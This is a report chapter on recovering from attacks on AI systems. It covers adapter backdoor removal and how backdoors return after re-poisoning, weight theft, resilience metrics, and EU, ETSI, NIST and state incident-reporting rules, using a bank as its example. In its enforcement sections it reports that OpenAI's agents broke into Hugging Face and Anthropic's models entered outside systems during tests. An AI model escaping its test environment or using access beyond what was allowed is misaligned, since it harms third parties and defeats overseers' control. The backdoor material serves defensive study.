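Other methods edit a model's weights directly, without further training. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, small files of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. They looked for the direction in which a trigger changes the adapter's output and removed that direction from its weights. The edit took less than five seconds and cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. Unlike the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), it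 did not require knowing the trigger.

Fu and Gao then fine-tuned the repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked at least 91.7% of the time for nearly all the repair methods they tested, and after two passes it worked every time for all of them. The repairs had stopped the attack without removing much of what the models had learned from it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that process images, where as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a backdoor after the most common kind of repair.

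The repairs differ less in practice than in these figures. A model that had never been poisoned also acquired the backdoor after two passes, so the incomplete repair saved the attacker only one pass. With Fu and Gao's more thorough edit, the rate was zero after one pass and about 43% after two, which is better than for a clean model but still poor. For a system that retrains regularly, keeping poison out of new data therefore matters more than the choice between these repairs.

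A company can also remove a backdoor in an adapter much more simply, by deleting the adapter. This works if the company trusts the underlying model, because the backdoor lies entirely in the adapter's extra weights. The company loses the customisation, but it can train a new adapter on its own data.

### Losses that no repair can reverse

Rollback reverses an attacker's changes to a system, but it can't take back what the attacker copied. If a thief copies the weights of the bank's classifier, the thief will still have them even after the bank fully restores its servers.

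A company can make some stolen secrets, such as passwords, useless by replacing them, because its systems then reject the old ones. Stolen model weights work without the company's systems, so training a new model does not disable them. They remain usable unless the thief took only an encrypted file and not the key.

Replacing the model can still limit what the thief does next. If the bank retrains the classifier with different features, some of the payments the thief tested on the stolen copy will no longer fool it, though others probably will. A court may be able to stop a competitor from selling a service built on stolen weights, but a criminal who uses them in secret is harder to stop. A stolen language model also becomes somewhat less valuable as better ones come out.

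Leaked personal data is worse because people cannot replace it. A customer can get a new card number, but not a new medical history or date of birth. If the assistant revealed such details, the bank can delete them from its document store and stop further leaks, but it cannot take them back from whoever received them. Removing details that the model learned in training is harder. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that after such removal, a model can still be distinguished from one retrained without the data, even when no attacker has interfered.

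The bank should therefore spend more on preventing theft than on preventing damage it can undo. If it has saved versions to restore, it can recover from a day of poisoned training data with some work and some fraud losses, but it has no equivalent remedy after someone copies a million customers' records.

### The resilience curve

To compare two incidents, or two systems, an organisation needs a number that reflects both how badly performance fell and how long it stayed down. Engineers often use a resilience curve for this. Q(t) is the system's performance at time t as a share of normal, so it is 1 on an ordinary day and 0 when nothing works. The loss is the area between the curve and normal performance:

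loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the incident to the end of recovery

If t is in hours, the loss is the equivalent number of hours with no service. A 5% drop that lasts 48 hours causes a loss of 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 hours, while a 60% drop that lasts two hours causes a loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 hours. The long, mild incident causes twice the loss, although the short one would attract far more attention.

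The area is a poor guide to harm when harm does not grow in proportion to the drop in performance. A hospital might manage for two days with a system that is 5% worse but lose patients if the system is 40% worse for two hours. An organisation should therefore also set a minimum level of performance and record any time spent below it.

The result depends even more on what Q measures. Suppose the bank receives a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier normally stops 900 of the fraudulent ones. A fraudster's poisoning attack lowers this to 810, and the bank takes 18 days (432 hours) to notice. Ignoring false alarms, the three measures in the table give very different losses for this attack.

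| What Q measures | Normal day | Day under attack | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the service is running | 100% | 100% | 0 hours |
| Payments classified correctly | 999,900 | 999,810 | 0.04 hours |
| Fraudulent payments stopped | 900 | 810 | 43.2 hours |

Q has to measure how well the system does the job that the attacker is trying to disrupt. Uptime would be perfect throughout the attack, because the classifier answered every query on time. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect small attacks and barely better as a measure of loss. Q should also fall when honest customers have to wait, because otherwise a classifier that blocked every payment would get a perfect score.

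Loss must be measured from when the attack begins to have an effect, even though the bank learns about it later. Suppose that after discovering the poison, the bank spends six hours on fixed rules that stop half as much fraud as usual, which adds another three hours of loss. The total is 46.2 hours measured from the compromise, but only three measured from discovery. If loss were measured from discovery, a bank that took a year to notice the poison would get the same score as one that noticed in a day, and a bank that never noticed would record no loss. In the Hugging Face breach, measuring from discovery would leave out most of the weekend in which the agents were active.

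The end of the incident also needs a definition. Suppose the repaired classifier stops 1% less fraud than before and nobody improves it. Over a year, that adds the equivalent of 0.01 × 8,760 = 87.6 hours of full loss, more than the attack caused. A bank that closes the incident as soon as the classifier is running again would not count this loss.

The curve does not show theft, because Q stays at 1 when someone copies the weights. The bank has to report such losses separately, for example as the number of customers whose records were copied.

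### Standards and research measures

International standards do not yet provide a ready-made resilience score. *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (ISO/IEC 9837), published in June 2026, has no chapter devoted to metrics. Its framework has three layers: goals (avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity), the means of achieving them, and specific techniques.

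The draft of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024) defines recovery as regaining lost capability after degradation, whether the system regains less than it lost, as much, or more. A supplier could therefore claim recovery while its product still worked worse than before, so a contract should state the required level of performance. The draft also defines "protective recovery" as making sure that restoring one part does not cause unacceptable loss, as restoring a poisoned backup would.

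A separate planned ISO/IEC technical specification, TS 25864, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025), is meant to provide methods and "quantifiable metrics" for assessing an AI system's resilience. The ballot on whether to start the project opened on 19 November 2025. Specifications usually take years to write after that stage, so companies have good reason to choose their own measures before this one is published.

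Researchers have also developed measures of repair quality, which the resilience curve does not capture. Goel and colleagues ask what share of the poisoned data a developer must find for a repair to work nearly as well as retraining without any of that data. A method that needs 10% is far more useful than one that needs 90%. Fu and Gao measure how quickly a backdoor returns when the model is exposed to a few poisoned examples again. Two repairs that both reduce the attack success rate to zero can differ widely on this measure.

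The bank can measure its resilience before anyone attacks it. In a copy of the training system, a small team plants marked payments on a day it keeps secret, and the rest of the staff have to notice the problem, choose a version to restore and get it running. Because the team knows which payments carried the poison and when they entered, the bank can time the recovery from that moment and check whether any poison survived the repair, which it can seldom do after a real attack.

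## What do laws and technical standards require?

The bank's recovery drill is good practice, but the law does not yet require one. The EU's AI Act sets detailed security duties for high-risk systems, but these duties do not apply until December 2027 and probably won't cover the bank's classifier or assistant. The Act's duties for developers of the most powerful models already apply, and the European Commission may soon open its first formal investigations under them. Technical standards cover many more systems, but most are voluntary, and an auditor can check an organisation's documents far more easily than its resistance to attack.

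### Are the bank's systems high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system as outside the high-risk category if its main purpose is fraud detection.

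The bank's fraud classifier is therefore not high-risk. Neither is the assistant, because answering account questions and issuing refunds are not on the list. If the bank began using fraud scores to decide who gets a loan, the exception would probably no longer apply. A separate model that scores loan applicants would be high-risk.

The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, not by how often criminals attack them. So the security duties that would apply to the loan model do not apply to the fraud classifier, even though thieves have the most reason to manipulate it.

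### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 contains the security duties for high-risk systems. The table follows the wording of *Article 15* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

| Paragraph | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Which level is appropriate |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy, robustness and other performance | Whether anyone will develop a measure of cybersecurity, which the paragraph does not name |
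| 3 | The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it | Attack success rates, which the provider need not state |
| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs | How to do so: backup and fail-safe plans are options |
| 5 | The system must resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance | Which measures suit the risk |

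Paragraph 5 covers data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Providers need measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. For poisoning of the loan model, the bank could restrict who may add training data (prevent), test each new version on a fixed set of applications (detect), stop retraining when the results look wrong (respond), restore a clean version (resolve) and send large loan applications to a clerk in the meantime (control).

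The list of attacks in Article 15(5) omits prompt injection and jailbreaks, but the paragraph's general duty is wide enough to include them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) places jailbreaks under cybersecurity for this reason. It also notes that the Act puts accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, whereas the EU's older Cybersecurity Act puts both under cybersecurity. A certificate under the older law can count towards compliance with Article 15, so a provider may have to work with two definitions.

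Article 15 leaves the details to technical standards. If the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the AI standards by 30 April 2025. The work ran late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected.

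The Omnibus postponed the duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also confirmed that a high-risk system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

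### Duties for the most powerful models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four duties, in force since August 2025. Developers must test their models, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

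Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its security chapter, each developer states which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders, and chooses protections that match. This approach resembles that of RAND's security levels and gives a regulator something definite to check. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

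Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Its first targets may be OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose models entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

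Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Its AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

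Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

The companies' best defence is the research exemption. Article 2 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

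The text of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission several arguments for applying it to the Hugging Face case. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Act's explanatory note on this duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters because OpenAI says an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the case.

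Article 2 also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this is weaker support for the Commission than it appears, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Both companies meant to keep their tests inside a simulation, even though the agents got out. A company would find it harder to claim the exemption for a model that was already on sale when it was tested, so the outcome may depend on which models were involved in each incident.

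### Thirteen principles from ETSI

A bank whose AI system is not classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act can still follow the European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. The standard covers AI systems in any industry, except systems that academics build purely for research. It is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

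ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run it, and data custodians control who may use its data and keep that data intact. The bank has all three roles for its classifier. For the assistant, the model's supplier is a developer and the bank is the system operator. The bank also becomes a developer if it adapts the model.

| Phase | Principles | Who is mainly responsible |
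|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff in AI threats; 2. design for security; 3. assess threats; 4. keep people responsible | Developers and operators, with data custodians for training |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. secure the infrastructure; 7. secure the supply chain; 8. document data, models and prompts; 9. test | Developers for documents; developers and operators for the rest, with data custodians for assets and suppliers |
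| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates; 12. monitor behaviour | Developers and operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely | Developers and operators |

ETSI's standards require ("shall") developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but only recommend ("should") that operators make sure they can restore a known good state. They also require operators to log what users and the system do, but only recommend analysing the logs. An organisation could therefore meet these requirements without being able to restore a known good state and without anyone reading its logs.

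The bank should treat several of the recommendations as requirements.

| Provision | Force | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Grant only the permissions a system needs | Shall | Let the assistant read one customer's account at a time and cap its refunds |
| Repeat evaluations of released models before using them | Shall | Test the supplier's model with the bank's own tools and documents |
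| Test the recovery plan | Shall | Run the drill with marked payments |
| Be able to restore a good state | Should | Keep clean versions from before the oldest attack it might discover |
| Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour | Should | Look for many refunds to one account |
| Delete data and settings securely at retirement | Shall | Erase the old classifier's data and settings, including copies in test systems |

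The last provision can conflict with recovery, because the bank may need an old classifier for rollback or as evidence. The bank should set a deletion date for each version when saving it, and suspend deletion during an investigation.

Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. This requirement is particularly useful for prompt injection. The assistant's supplier would have to admit in writing that a hidden instruction may still manipulate its model, and the bank would have to warn its customers. Customers can do little about the risk, but the admission gives the bank a reason to limit the assistant's access to money.

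### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST is writing a guide for organisations that already use its general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes. The guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the framework to securing the parts of AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft, IR 8596, is dated 16 December 2025, and NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026.

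The profile is broader than ETSI's standard, since two of its three tasks apply even to organisations with no AI system of their own. The bank could use the profile to fit AI into its existing security programme, and ETSI's standard to decide what its developers and suppliers each have to do.

### How soon must a company report an incident?

The EU's deadlines depend on the kind of system and the harm. The first row of the table comes from the European Commission's *Article 73*. California's rules come from its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, and New York's from the RAISE Act, signed that December.

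| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 15 days for serious harm; 10 after a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
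| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. The EU code treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's law counts such a theft only if it results in death or injury, so if a spy copied a developer's weights, the developer might not have to report it there.

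Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which helps when the cause of an attack takes weeks to establish. It also requires a provider to inform the authorities before investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect later findings about the cause. If attackers poisoned the bank's loan model, engineers should copy the compromised version before experimenting on it.

Banks may seldom have to report incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance limits reports under the Act to violations of fundamental rights in cases where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it. These deadlines would also apply to a major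 attack on the fraud classifier, even though the classifier is not high-risk.

### What an auditor can check

ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others. An auditor can test this in minutes by computing the hash of the file the bank received and comparing it with the published one. Every competent auditor will get the same result.

ETSI also requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". There is no accepted test for this yet, so an auditor would have to decide how many attempts to allow, what the attacker knows, and which success rate is low enough to pass. The number of attempts matters because success rates can rise several-fold with more of them, as they did in Anthropic's screen-operating test. Two auditors could make reasonable choices and still disagree about the same model. Article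 15's requirement for an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity has the same problem.

Auditors may check only that a test took place. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes/no checks such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A provider could pass that check with a report on a fixed list of old attacks.

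### Higher floor or more paperwork?

The Commission makes a modest case for minimum requirements. In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, it accepts that a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works" but wants rules so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". The case is stronger for security than for accuracy, because customers can notice wrong answers but can rarely judge a product's defences before an attack. The victim may also be someone other than a customer, as when OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face.

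Baselines also address attackers' most common route in, which was the software around the model in IBM's 2026 survey. Keeping an inventory, restricting permissions and checking suppliers would help protect that software, and none of these measures requires progress in machine learning.

Critics can reply that organisations focus on whatever an auditor checks. ETSI lets operators use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if they record their reasons, assess the risk and add mitigating controls. A careless bank could fill in the forms and accept every model, including some that a careful bank would reject through the same process. Documents can also create false confidence. OpenAI had monitoring and on-call staff before the Hugging Face breach and would have passed a check for both, but the staff let the test continue after an accurate alarm.

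The critics are right about requirements that nobody can test, but much less so about requirements for hashes, permissions and recovery. A regulator could reduce the paperwork problem by asking for results that are hard to produce without doing the work. For example, it could ask the bank for the date of its last drill, the number of hours from the first poisoned payment to a clean classifier, and the number of marked payments that still got through afterwards, instead of a copy of its recovery plan.
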